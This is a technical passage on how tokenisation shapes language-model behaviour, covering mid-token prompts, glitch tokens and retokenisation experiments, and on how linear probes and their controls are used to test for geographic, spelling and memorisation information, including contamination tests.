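Models learn a good deal about spelling, and probes can read letters from the vectors of single tokens. Spelling helps a model process ordinary text because related words can be split into different tokens. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries", so a model that has learned how all three tokens are spelled can relate the two words. A wrong letter count therefore has at least two possible causes. The model may not have learned how the token is spelled, or it may have learned the spelling and still miscounted the letters.

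### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

The end of a prompt forces a token boundary, which may fall where the tokeniser would never have put one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, gave Llama 3.2 1B a text ending in "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is "g", but the model gave it a probability of 0.002. It knew the phrase, because after "natural language" it gave " processing" a probability of 0.788. (The space at the start is part of the token.)

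The model gives "g" a low probability because " processing" was always a single token in the training data. The tokeniser splits the unfinished word into " process" and "in", and "g" never followed those two tokens in training, so the low probability correctly reflects the training data.

English prompts that end with a complete word rarely stop partway through a token, because tokens usually can't continue across a space. But a stray space at the end of the prompt is enough to cause this problem. Chinese has no spaces between words, and between 14 and 25 per cent of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. In German, a tokeniser may split "Eigelb" (egg yolk, from "Ei" and "gelb") into E·igel·b, so a prompt that ends after "Ei" stops partway through a token. Code has the problem most often, because tokenisers merge runs of punctuation such as "():".

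Xu and colleagues measured the effect by asking models to repeat a sentence, which is a very easy task. They supplied the start of the copy, cut off at a natural boundary that fell in the middle of a token, then repeated the test with the prompt shortened to the previous token boundary. The table gives the percentage of correct continuations by Qwen3-32B for both prompts, and for two methods of repairing the original prompt.

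| Text | Prompt ends inside a token | Prompt shortened to the boundary | Original prompt with token healing | Original prompt with ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.4 | 93.9 | 99.1 | 100 |
| German | 16.4 | 89.5 | 83.2 | 100 |
| Code | 5.1 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 100 |

Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model begin its output with the removed characters. This fails if the correct token boundary is further back. ByteSampler instead considers every valid token sequence that covers the prompt, so the model can use a token that spans the end of the prompt. ByteSampler uses exactly the same characters as the first column, so missing information did not cause the errors there.

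Larger models did no better, and some did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokeniser splits text and therefore assign a lower probability to "g" coming next.

A continuation test can fail for the same reason. If the researcher cuts a memorised passage at an arbitrary character, the model may give the real ending a very low probability. Hayes and colleagues avoid this by converting the passage to tokens before they split it. Chat models mostly avoid the problem too, because chat software puts a special marker between the user's text and the reply.

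### Tokens that hardly occur in training

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described strange errors involving certain GPT tokens in *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*. They were grouping tokens by their embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token, and kept finding odd strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" near the centre of the whole set. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these two strings, it replied "distribute" to the first and "182" to the second.

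They then asked an older GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It failed on a few thousand, so they tested those again on ChatGPT, which failed on 374 of them. With 241 of these, the model was "merely confused" by part of a common word, and repeated "ysics" as "physics", for example. The other 133 or so led to evasions, insults or unrelated words. The GPT-3 model sometimes replied "You are a banana" when asked to repeat " guiActiveUn".

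Readers traced several of the strings to a list of usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the tokeniser from rawer web text than it used to train the models. The names would then have been common enough to get their own tokens but almost absent from the training data. One commenter counted 99 GPT-2 tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus.

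If a token never occurs in the training data, its input vector stays close to its random starting value. When a user types the string, the later layers receive a vector they were not trained to process. Training also pushes the token's output probability towards zero, which makes the token hard for the model to repeat even if it interprets the request correctly.

Leftover merges can produce such tokens even when the string is common in the corpus. GPT-2's tokens are numbered in the order they were added, and "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are numbers 40,240 to 40,242. The first two were probably intermediate merges in building the third and rarely occurred outside it. *A new class of glitch tokens* proposes using such neighbouring numbers to find suspicious tokens without access to the model or its training data.

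*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) automated the search. It ranks tokens by signs of little training in their embeddings, then prompts the model to repeat the most suspicious ones. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the researchers could compare these signs with how often each token appeared in the data. Newer models still have the problem. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, links to a similar search in which DeepSeek's models mistook the token " Nameeee" for emoji or a mathematical expression.

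Errors on under-trained tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" depend on both the tokeniser and the training data. The model would have useful vectors for this name if GPT-2's tokeniser split it into shorter, well-trained tokens, or if the name had been common in the training data. These errors are therefore an exception to the rule that patterns from tokenisation change little when word frequencies change.

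*Fishing for Magikarp* gives some evidence that under-trained tokens can result from a mismatch between the tokeniser's training data and the model's. GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2 use the same tokeniser but were trained on different data, and the paper confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained only in GPT-J and Phi-2. The models also differ in design, which could affect the result. For instance, GPT-2 uses the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens, while GPT-J has a separate set for each. GPT-NeoX is better evidence because its developers built the tokeniser and trained the model on the same data, and it has very few under-trained tokens.

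### Changing only the split

To find out whether tokenisation causes a pattern, a researcher can give the model the same text split into different tokens. The wording, weights and training data stay the same, so only the tokenisation changes. For example, many characters outside the Latin alphabet take up several bytes, and a tokeniser that works on bytes can create "incomplete tokens" that end partway through a character. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) combined such tokens into phrases that made models produce false or unrelated answers. The same phrases rarely did this when split differently, so the characters themselves were not the cause.

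Zheng and colleagues applied the test much more widely. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same questions with the usual tokenisation and with one token per character. The table shows the model's percentage scores on some of the tasks.

| Task | Usual split | One token per character | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6 | 82.9 | +14.3 |
| Finding words whose first letters form an acronym | 49.7 | 57.4 | +7.7 |
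| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 | +7.0 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 76.6 | 63.0 | −13.6 |
| Manipulating letters, words and sentences (CUTE) | 68.0 | 52.7 | −15.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.0 | 66.0 | −16.0 |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 68.2 | 44.2 | −24.0 |

A different grouping of digits also improved the model's arithmetic. The letter-counting result is informative because the model had never trained on text split into single characters, and splitting text this way lowered its score on most tasks. If the usual split had not obscured information the model needed, its letter counting should have stayed the same or become worse. With 1,001 questions, the seven-point gain is unlikely to be chance.

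Changing the split removed about a fifth of the counting errors. Hidden letters probably caused more than that, since the unfamiliar split must have caused some new errors. But the model still got 26.5 per cent of the questions wrong with every letter visible, so hidden letters probably aren't the only cause.

The gain might also come from extra computation before the model answers, because a ten-character word split into characters takes up ten positions instead of one or two. The extra positions don't help in general, given the losses in the rest of the table, but they might help with counting. Padding the usual split to the same length would be a useful control.

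A decline is much harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues showed models two versions of a word, one misspelled and one correct but split into unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose correctly 55.8 per cent of the time and its base model 48.2 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Both could repeat unusually split words more than 90 per cent of the time. The models evidently recognised the words but took them for misspellings, which could lower their scores on almost any task.

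CUTE includes some letter tasks, but it also tests rearranging words and sentences. Splitting text into single characters helps little with those tasks, and the unfamiliar split still lowers scores. This probably explains part of the drop on CUTE, so the drop may be weaker evidence against the letter-counting result than it first appears.

Base models continue a text in the style of the prompt, and they seem to treat unusually split words as misspellings, so they produce misspellings too. One replied to a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". Base models are usually better for continuation tests, but a chat model is easier to interpret here. The same effect could stop a model from reciting a passage, so a failure to recite after a change of split is only weak evidence that the model's memory depends on the exact tokens. The researcher would also have to show that the change harms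 the model's handling of new text less than its recitation.

Two controls make a drop in scores easier to interpret. The first is a set of similar tasks that should not depend on the token boundary being tested. The second is a set of other splits with equally small pieces, because scores tend to fall as the pieces get smaller. The size of the drop also depends on the model. With one token per character, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept an average of 90.8 per cent of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks, while Llama kept 79.4 per cent and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 62.0 per cent.

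The same approach could test for seams at multiples of ten in the land-and-water map. Llama 3.1's tokeniser normally keeps 34 as one token, but a researcher can feed the model the two digits separately. If seams appeared only with separate digits, they would come from tokenisation. If the whole map became blurrier instead, the unfamiliar split would be the more likely cause. The test probably wouldn't work with a Qwen model, because its tokeniser already splits numbers into single digits, which leaves no other split to try.

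### Words just inside and outside the vocabulary

Changing the split of a prompt shows what a finished model does with unfamiliar tokens. It doesn't show what the model would have learned if the tokeniser had always split a word differently. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, set out to measure that for one property of a tokeniser, whether a string has its own token. For a string *v*, the effect is

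$$\psi_v = Y_1(v) - Y_0(v)$$

where *Y*₁ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the characters of *v*, over all the contexts in which they occur, if *v* is in the vocabulary. *Y*₀ is the same average if it isn't, so that the model has to produce the characters as two or more tokens. Any one model has trained with only one of these vocabularies, so one of the two values is always missing.

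Comparing strings that have their own token with strings that don't would not show whether tokenisation causes a pattern. The word "hello" has its own token because it is common, while the musical term "appoggiatura" is too rare to have one, so a model would predict "hello" better with any tokeniser.

Lesci and colleagues solve this with regression discontinuity, a method from the social sciences. Suppose a school gives a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 80 points on a test. Pupils who score 79 and 80 have nearly the same ability, so a sudden difference in their later results probably comes from the scholarship. Byte pair encoding creates a similar cutoff because it adds tokens one at a time until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose, such as 32,000. The merges just before and after that point have nearly the same frequency in the corpus, but only the earlier ones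 get a token.

The experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers let the tokeniser continue to 320,000 tokens, which gave them a ranked list of the merges it would have made, then cut the list at 32,000.
2. They trained a small model of 57 million parameters with the shorter vocabulary.
3. They recorded the average log-probability of strings within a window of 5,000 ranks around the cutoff. They left out strings that are part of longer tokens, because giving the longer string a token also affects the shorter one.
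4. They fitted a line to the results, with a possible jump at the cutoff:

$$Y(v) = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{\text{rank}(v)}{1000} + \psi\,W(v) + \text{error}$$

Here *W* is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the others. The slope β allows for the gradual change with rank, and ψ is the size of the jump.

At the cutoff, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings with their own token and −10.60 for those without one. This difference of 2.88 nats (natural-log units) means that having its own token made the same string between 17 and 18 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

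The design relies on a continuity assumption. If no string near the cutoff had changed status, the average log-probability would have changed smoothly with rank, without a jump at 32,000. The assumption would fail if something else changed at exactly that point, for example if a developer had chosen the vocabulary size to include a particular group of words. Lesci and colleagues fixed the sizes beforehand, so the assumption seems safe here. The estimate also depends on fitting the right curve, but more flexible curves gave similar results, as did windows of different widths with at least 1,000 strings on each side.

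A perfect model would show no effect, because it would give a string the right probability however the tokeniser split it. An untrained model shows a very large one. If all 32,000 tokens are equally likely, a string of one token has a probability of 1/32,000 and a string of two tokens has the square of that, a difference of about 10.4 nats. During training, the effect in the small model fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps and then slowly grew again. It was about the same in models with 340 million and 850 million parameters, so it isn't clear that much larger models would be free of it.

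The estimate applies to strings near the cutoff, which are fairly rare. It was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, possibly because strings near that cutoff are more common and the model is trained more on assembling them from pieces. The effect may therefore also be smaller for a very common word such as "Land", although Lesci and colleagues think their result extends beyond strings near the cutoff.

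Even a small tokenisation effect could change the land-and-water map. If "Land" were one token and "Water" two, a 1-nat advantage for "Land" would raise a pixel's probability of land from 0.50 to 0.73. henry partly avoids this by counting only the first piece of a split word, though "La" can also start other words. This advantage, like any general bias towards "Land", could move the coastlines but couldn't produce the continents.

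### Comparing models with different tokenisers

Comparing finished models is easier and more common. Suppose the Qwen map had seams at multiples of ten and the GPT-4.1 map had none. The difference might come from how the two tokenisers split numbers, but the models also differ in size, training data and chat training. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark results have the same weakness. OLMo handled unusual splits worst, but it also had the lowest average score with the usual ones, so its tokeniser may not have contributed.

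Training two models on the same data with different tokenisers removes most of these differences. This is expensive, and a new tokeniser changes how many words are split, so the result is hard to trace to any one word. Lesci and colleagues add that the comparison measures the average effect for a type of model, not the effect in the particular model someone wants to explain. Their own method needs only one training run, but it requires the list of merges that the tokeniser would have made next. Developers rarely publish that list, even for open models such as Pythia and OLMo, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models.

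## Linear probes on the residual stream and their controls

Splitting a word into letters doesn't show what information a model has about it when the word arrives as a single token. Researchers usually look for that information with a linear probe, a linear regression or classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations. If the land-and-water map comes from an internal representation of position, a probe should be able to recover latitude and longitude from the residual stream.

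### Fitting a probe for latitude and longitude

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted such probes to Meta's Llama 2 models. Their largest dataset has 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places, all with reasonably popular Wikipedia articles. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run each name through the model and save the residual stream at the last token of the name, at every layer. An earlier token won't do, because at "New" the model has not yet reached "York".
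2. For one layer, put the saved vectors into a table *A* with one row per place, and the true coordinates into a table *Y*. Set some places aside for testing.
3. With the remaining places, find the weights *W* that best predict *Y* from *A*.
4. Predict the coordinates of the test places and compare them with the true ones.

The third step uses ridge regression, which chooses

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

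The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The residual stream of the largest Llama 2 model has 8,192 numbers, so the probe has 8,192 weights for each coordinate. Without the penalty, it could fit chance patterns in the places it was trained on.

The usual score is *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than predicting the average position for every place. At a layer 60 per cent of the way through the network, the world probe scored 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion one. Scores rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network raised the larger model's score only from 0.91 to 0.93, so the linear probe recovered nearly all the position information that the neural network could.

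A probe with an *R*² of 0.91 can still make large errors. If the longitudes in a dataset have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, its typical error is about 21 degrees, the difference in longitude between London and Warsaw. For places within New York City, the same model's probe had an *R*² of only 0.36.

Latitude and longitude also have an awkward seam. The longitudes 179° E and 179° W are two degrees apart on the Earth, but a regression treats them as 358 degrees apart. *There is a globe in your LLM* avoids this by predicting a position in three dimensions. For latitude φ and longitude θ, with the Earth's radius as the unit, the target is

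$$(x, y, z) = (\cos\varphi\cos\theta,\; \cos\varphi\sin\theta,\; \sin\varphi)$$

The probe used activations from 70 per cent of the way through Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its predictions for test places were off by an average of 535 miles (about 860 kilometres), measured in a straight line through the Earth. The author had removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't identify their countries, so the average error for all places would probably be larger.

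We can't tell from the success of both probes whether the model stores a flat map, a globe or neither. Commenters on the post pointed out that simple word embeddings, learned from word co-occurrence alone, also yield coordinates. Either probe could also work on a model that represented only which region each place belongs to, because a linear map can assign any coordinates to each region.

### Holding out whole countries

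Gurnee and Tegmark raise this last objection themselves. Suppose a model has one feature for each country, such as "is in Portugal", and no other geographic information. A probe can multiply each feature by the latitude of the country's centre and add up the results. It then puts every place in the middle of its country, and the map looks quite good, but the geography comes from the coordinates the researchers gave the probe.

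A random test split can't show whether a probe relies on country features such as "is in Portugal" or on position axes shared across countries, because a test town such as Braga has Porto and Lisbon in the training set. Holding out all of Portugal makes the "is in Portugal" feature inactive for every training place, so ridge regression gives it no weight. A probe that relies on country features then places Portuguese towns near the average position of all the training places. If the model represents position along shared axes, the probe can learn those axes from other countries and still place Portugal to the west of Spain.

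Gurnee and Tegmark scored their probes by proximity error. For each place, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position. A perfect probe scores 0 and random predictions score 0.5. The table gives the average for the largest Llama 2 model.

| What they held out | Error when the region is in the training data | Error when the whole region is held out |
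|---|---|---|
| Countries of the world | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US states | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Boroughs of New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 |

The error for countries more than doubled but stayed well below chance, so features for single countries can't explain the whole map. The probes tended to place a held-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because features for groups of countries could have the same effect. A feature for southern Europe, for instance, would put Portugal near Spain and Italy without encoding its position more precisely. The result for the boroughs is close to chance, so there is little evidence of a shared map of the city.

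They also held out whole types of place to test whether the model represented latitude separately for cities and natural landmarks. The error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so most of what the probe learned carried over between types.

A probe for the land-and-water map would need a target other than latitude and longitude, because henry's prompts already contain them. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It gives models locations as continuous encodings instead of written coordinates, and finds that probes recover the coordinates at least as well. But an encoding of a location already contains its position, so this result shows only that the layers preserve the information, not that the model learned geography from text.

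It would be more useful to train a probe to predict whether each point is really land or water. On a two-degree grid, nearly every randomly chosen test point has training neighbours with the same answer, so the probe could fill in the map from those neighbours. The test set should therefore be a large region, such as all of Africa and the seas around it. If a probe trained on the rest of the globe could locate the African coast, that information would have to come from the model.

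### Random labels

A probe is itself a trained model, so part of its score may come from what it has learned from the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training the same probe again on random labels, which they call a control task. They define selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

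Their main example is predicting parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates GPT-2. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of 45 tags and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "table" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags but by more than 21 on the random ones, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

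Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes it easier for the probe to memorise their tags.

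*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, whereas real tags depend on context. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes. Low selectivity may therefore only mean that the activations preserve each word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

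Random labels are also a poor control for place names because most names occur only once in the dataset. Memorising the random label of one place doesn't help with any test place, so the control score will be close to chance however flexible the probe is. A stricter control would move each country, along with all its towns, to a random position on the map. If the probe fitted the scrambled map as well as the real one, it would be learning the arrangement of the countries from the labels.

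*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a grouped control of this kind. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve the task when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than the second control, so position alone does not explain their results.

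### Surface features and other baselines

High selectivity doesn't rule out a shortcut. Barez and colleagues write that it indicates the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong. A probe for latitude might be relying on climate or language, both of which vary with latitude, and it would still do far better on real labels than on random ones.

A nuisance baseline deals with some of these shortcuts. It is the best prediction of the property from surface features of the text, without the model's activations. The quantity of interest is then

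$$\text{excess} = \text{accuracy of the probe} - \text{accuracy of the nuisance baseline}$$

Suppose a probe classifies place names as European or not, with equal numbers of each, and gets 92 per cent right. With random labels it gets 50 per cent, so its selectivity is 42 points. A classifier given only the spelling, including endings such as "-burg" and letters such as "ø", gets 80 per cent right. Only the 12 points by which the probe beats this classifier need an explanation beyond spelling.

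Two further baselines use vectors from a network. The first is a probe on the embedding layer, where each token's vector depends only on the token itself. If the probe can already read a property there, the later layers didn't have to compute it, although training may have put it into the embeddings. The second is a probe on an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. That model's vectors still contain information about the input tokens, and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn a lot from it, so only the difference in probe performance between the trained and untrained models is due to training.

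In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) handle correlated properties by reversing the probe. They predict the activations from a set of known features, then remove one feature and measure how much worse the prediction gets. For places, the features could be country, language and coordinates. If removing the coordinates did not worsen the prediction, the activations would contain no linear information about position beyond what country and language already provide. Shen and colleagues found that grammatical features improved the prediction in text and speech models, even after accounting for the words themselves.

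### Letters inside GPT-J's tokens

Letters make a good test case because the input doesn't show them. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained 26 small neural networks as probes on the token embeddings of GPT-J, an open model from 2021. There was one probe for each letter, trained to predict whether a token contains it. The researchers used equal numbers of tokens with and without the letter, and they kept forms of the same word, such as "swim" and "swims", on the same side of the train-test split, which serves the same purpose as holding out a whole country.

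The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed letters and false alarms. Guessing scores about 50.

| What the probe receives | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-J token embeddings | 93.7 |
| GPT-2 token embeddings | 84.3 |
| GloVe, an older set of word vectors | 67.6 |
| Grammatical categories predicted from GPT-J's embeddings | 61.2 |
| Grammatical categories from a standard tagging program | 52.3 |
| Random vectors | 48.4 |

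The rows for grammatical categories are nuisance baselines. Grammar helps predict some letters, since about 85 per cent of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with 12 per cent of words in general. But it explains only a small part of GPT-J's score. Even the 61.2 may be too high for grammar alone, because the categories came from GPT-J's own embeddings and could contain some spelling information.

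Kaushal and Mahowald tested whether splitting related words differently, as with "dictionary" and "dictionaries", helps models learn spelling. They trained simple word vectors on text in which they had split 5 per cent of the words at random. The probe's F1 score rose from 63.2 to 66.0, a small but consistent gain.

In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, MW and JB found that linear probes detect this information almost as well as neural networks do. They also trained a linear probe for each possible first letter and chose the letter whose probe best matched a token's embedding. This gave the right letter for 98.7 per cent of tokens, while GPT-J itself answered correctly for 96.7 per cent when prompted. The probes' figure covers all 46,893 tokens made up of English letters, apparently including those used to train the probes, so accuracy on new tokens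 may be lower. Even so, GPT-J's embeddings contain information about letters that tokenisation hides from its input.

Results differ for newer models. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) probed the embeddings of Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Amber, which has a smaller vocabulary, to identify the letter at each position in a token. Linear probes failed, so they used neural networks. For the first three models, these identified the first letter more than 80 per cent of the time but did steadily worse on later letters. Yet Llama 3 spelled out 94 per cent of whole tokens correctly. When Hiraoka and Inui probed the layers while the models were spelling, probe accuracy rose sharply after the early layers and was nearly perfect by the final layers in the models that spelled better.

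They conclude that the models reconstruct the later letters during processing. But part of the late-layer result is to be expected, because the probe reads the vector the model is about to use to write the next letter. By then the model has also received the earlier letters, and the final "n" of "token" is easy to guess after "t, o, k, e". The embedding results are more informative, and they suggest that not all models share GPT-J's neat linear code for letters.

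### Near-perfect probes for memorised text

A probe that detected memorisation directly would be useful because continuation tests miss memorised text when chat training or an output filter suppresses it. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, reported such a probe for Pythia 1B, with 99.9 per cent accuracy.

Slonski began with 100 famous speeches, licences, Bible passages and similar texts that the model could continue with high confidence, and paired them with texts of similar style that it couldn't. Single neurons separated the two groups well. Slonski chose one in layer 10, used its activation to label two million tokens of web text as memorised or not memorised, and trained and tested the probes on these tokens.

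The 99.9 per cent therefore mainly measures how well the probes agree with one neuron in the same network. Slonski also notes that the memorised tokens came from particular kinds of text, such as books and licences, while the other tokens could come from anywhere, so a probe could learn to recognise the kind of text instead of memorisation. Accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent in a check on matched texts, but this independently confirms the result only if those texts differ from the ones Slonski used to select the neuron.

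Some of Slonski's own tests show that the probes respond to the kind of text, at least in early layers. Putting "Here is a passage from the Bible" in front of text that the model had not memorised raised the memorisation score at the first layer from 54 to 86 out of 100. By the last layer the score had dropped to 2, so the later layers corrected the error. With five memorised speeches in front of the text instead, the score was still 25 at the last layer.

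The late-layer probes may well detect that the model is reciting. They might also detect that it is predicting the next word with high confidence, which is why Slonski included repetitions and other predictable patterns among the examples labelled as not memorised. In either case, the probes find texts that the model can recite. A developer who suspects contamination also wants to find texts that the model trained on but can't recite.

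### Telling texts apart by their date

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, tried to answer this second question. They collected texts that a model had not seen, trained a copy of the model on half of them, and fitted a probe to tell the two halves apart from the copy's activations. They then applied the probe to the original model. On WikiMIA, a standard test set of Wikipedia passages, the probe did better than every existing method they compared it with.

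The WikiMIA benchmark treats passages about events before 2017 as seen and passages about events from 2023 onwards as unseen. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that classifiers can tell the two groups apart from the text alone, without querying the language model. Looking for the latest date in each passage identified 52.3 per cent of the seen texts, with 5 per cent false alarms. A classifier based on word counts identified 94.7 per cent, while the best published method that used the language model identified 43.2 per cent.

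Blind classifiers beat the best reported results on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined. One dataset was designed to avoid the problem by comparing research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. Even then, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain certain terms, including "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month. A probe trained on two sets like these can succeed by detecting the topic or date in the activations, and a language model would represent that information whether or not it had trained on the texts.

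The control novels and exam questions in continuation tests also differ in date from the suspected texts. This matters much less there, because recognising that a passage is old doesn't help a model produce its next 50 tokens exactly.

The probe's advantage nearly disappeared when the seen and unseen texts came from the same source. Liu and colleagues tested it on a model whose developers had deliberately added test questions to the training data. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random seen text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent. The probe reached 54.0 per cent for questions that appeared once in training and 51.9 per cent for those that appeared twice.

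### Braun's test for contamination

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to repair the method with two requirements. The first is a reference set that nobody could tell apart from the suspect texts by reading them. The safest way to get one is to split a single pool of questions at random before training and train the model on only one half. The second is to take activations before the model reaches the answer. Otherwise, a probe could detect how well the model does on the question, which can have causes other than contamination.

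Braun then fits a ridge probe at every layer to separate the suspect texts from the reference texts, and compares the probes with a nuisance baseline. The baseline uses raw token embeddings, short runs of characters, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and probabilities from a second language model that was not trained on the texts.

Braun found that testing whether the excess is above zero doesn't work. In simulations with no contamination, a test that should have had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent had a rate of 3 per cent with 96 surface features and 99 per cent with 1,200. With more features but the same number of texts, the baseline classifier is worse at identifying the useful features, so its accuracy falls and the probe appears to have an advantage.

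Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Surface differences are present from the embedding layer onwards, whereas signs of memorisation should appear later. If the weights *w* add up to zero across the layers, a constant baseline drops out of the sum:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(\text{accuracy}_\ell - \text{baseline}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\text{accuracy}_\ell$$

If three layers have accuracies of 55, 58 and 60 per cent and weights of −1, 0 and 1, the weighted sum is 5 percentage points, whatever the baseline.

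Surface differences can also become easier or harder to detect in deeper layers. To allow for this, Braun splits the reference texts into two groups that differ in some surface feature and measures the same profile for them. The model should have seen neither group, so any change across layers must come from surface differences. If this placebo comparison accounts for 3 of the 5 points in the example, 2 remain. A permutation test then shuffles the labels many times, refits the probes each time, and counts how often chance produces a result at least as large.

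Braun first applied the protocol to two small Pythia models. The nuisance baseline separated WikiMIA's two sets with about 86 per cent accuracy, so Braun gave no verdict on that dataset. Four comparisons between Pythia's training data and held-out text from the same corpus showed no contamination.

The most important test used a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its developers had added randomly selected questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, to its training data. One version was trained on them 7 times and another 50 times. The nuisance baseline was close to 50 per cent, as expected after a random split. The table gives the *p*-values, first with the placebo treated as exact and then with its uncertainty included.

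| Copies in training | Text the probe could use | *p*, placebo treated as exact | *p*, placebo's variance included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

One result looked like a detection, with *p* = 0.0075. It was suspicious because 50 copies should leave a stronger trace than 7, and because the same items pointed in the opposite direction when the probe had only the question. The problem was the placebo, which depends on a random split. When Braun repeated the split eight times, the placebo varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test result did under shuffled labels. Including that variance raised the *p*-value to 0.0745, above the usual threshold of 0.05. None of Braun's audits therefore shows contamination.

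The model in the PIQA tests had trained on the questions, so the protocol missed real contamination. In simulations, to detect contamination 80 per cent of the time, the protocol needed accuracy to rise by one to two points between the embedding layer and the best layer. The unstable placebo must make it less sensitive on real text. The trace may be too weak for the test to detect, or it may not exist in linear form at the point where Braun looked.

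Braun's and Slonski's results are compatible because Slonski selected texts that the model could recite, whereas Braun selected texts only by whether the model had seen them. But Slonski's probe has not passed a test as strict as Braun's. The Hubble models, which Wei and colleagues trained on randomly assigned passages, would allow such a test because differences in genre could not explain the probe's success.

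### What a probe's success or failure means

When a probe does well on properly held-out data and clearly beats its baselines, the property is linearly readable at that layer and token position, but the model may not use it. For example, the letters in a token can be read from GPT-J's embeddings, but when MW and JB asked GPT-J whether a given string contained a given letter, it did little better than guessing and tended to answer yes every time. Testing whether a model uses the property requires intervening on its activations.

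A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the property may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained a model on shortest routes through a map and probed it for the coordinates of places. The average error was 3.01 units of distance with a neural network probe and 18.68 with a linear one, so the linear probe alone would have badly underestimated how much the model encoded about the coordinates.

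A probe may also fail because the information is at a different token. Gurnee and Tegmark could read the publication date of a news headline more accurately from a full stop added at the end than from the headline's last word. For the smallest Qwen model, whose map is all land, a failed probe would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks geographic information. A probe that found the coast of a held-out continent would show that the information was there.

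## Patterns that come from word frequency and co-occurrence

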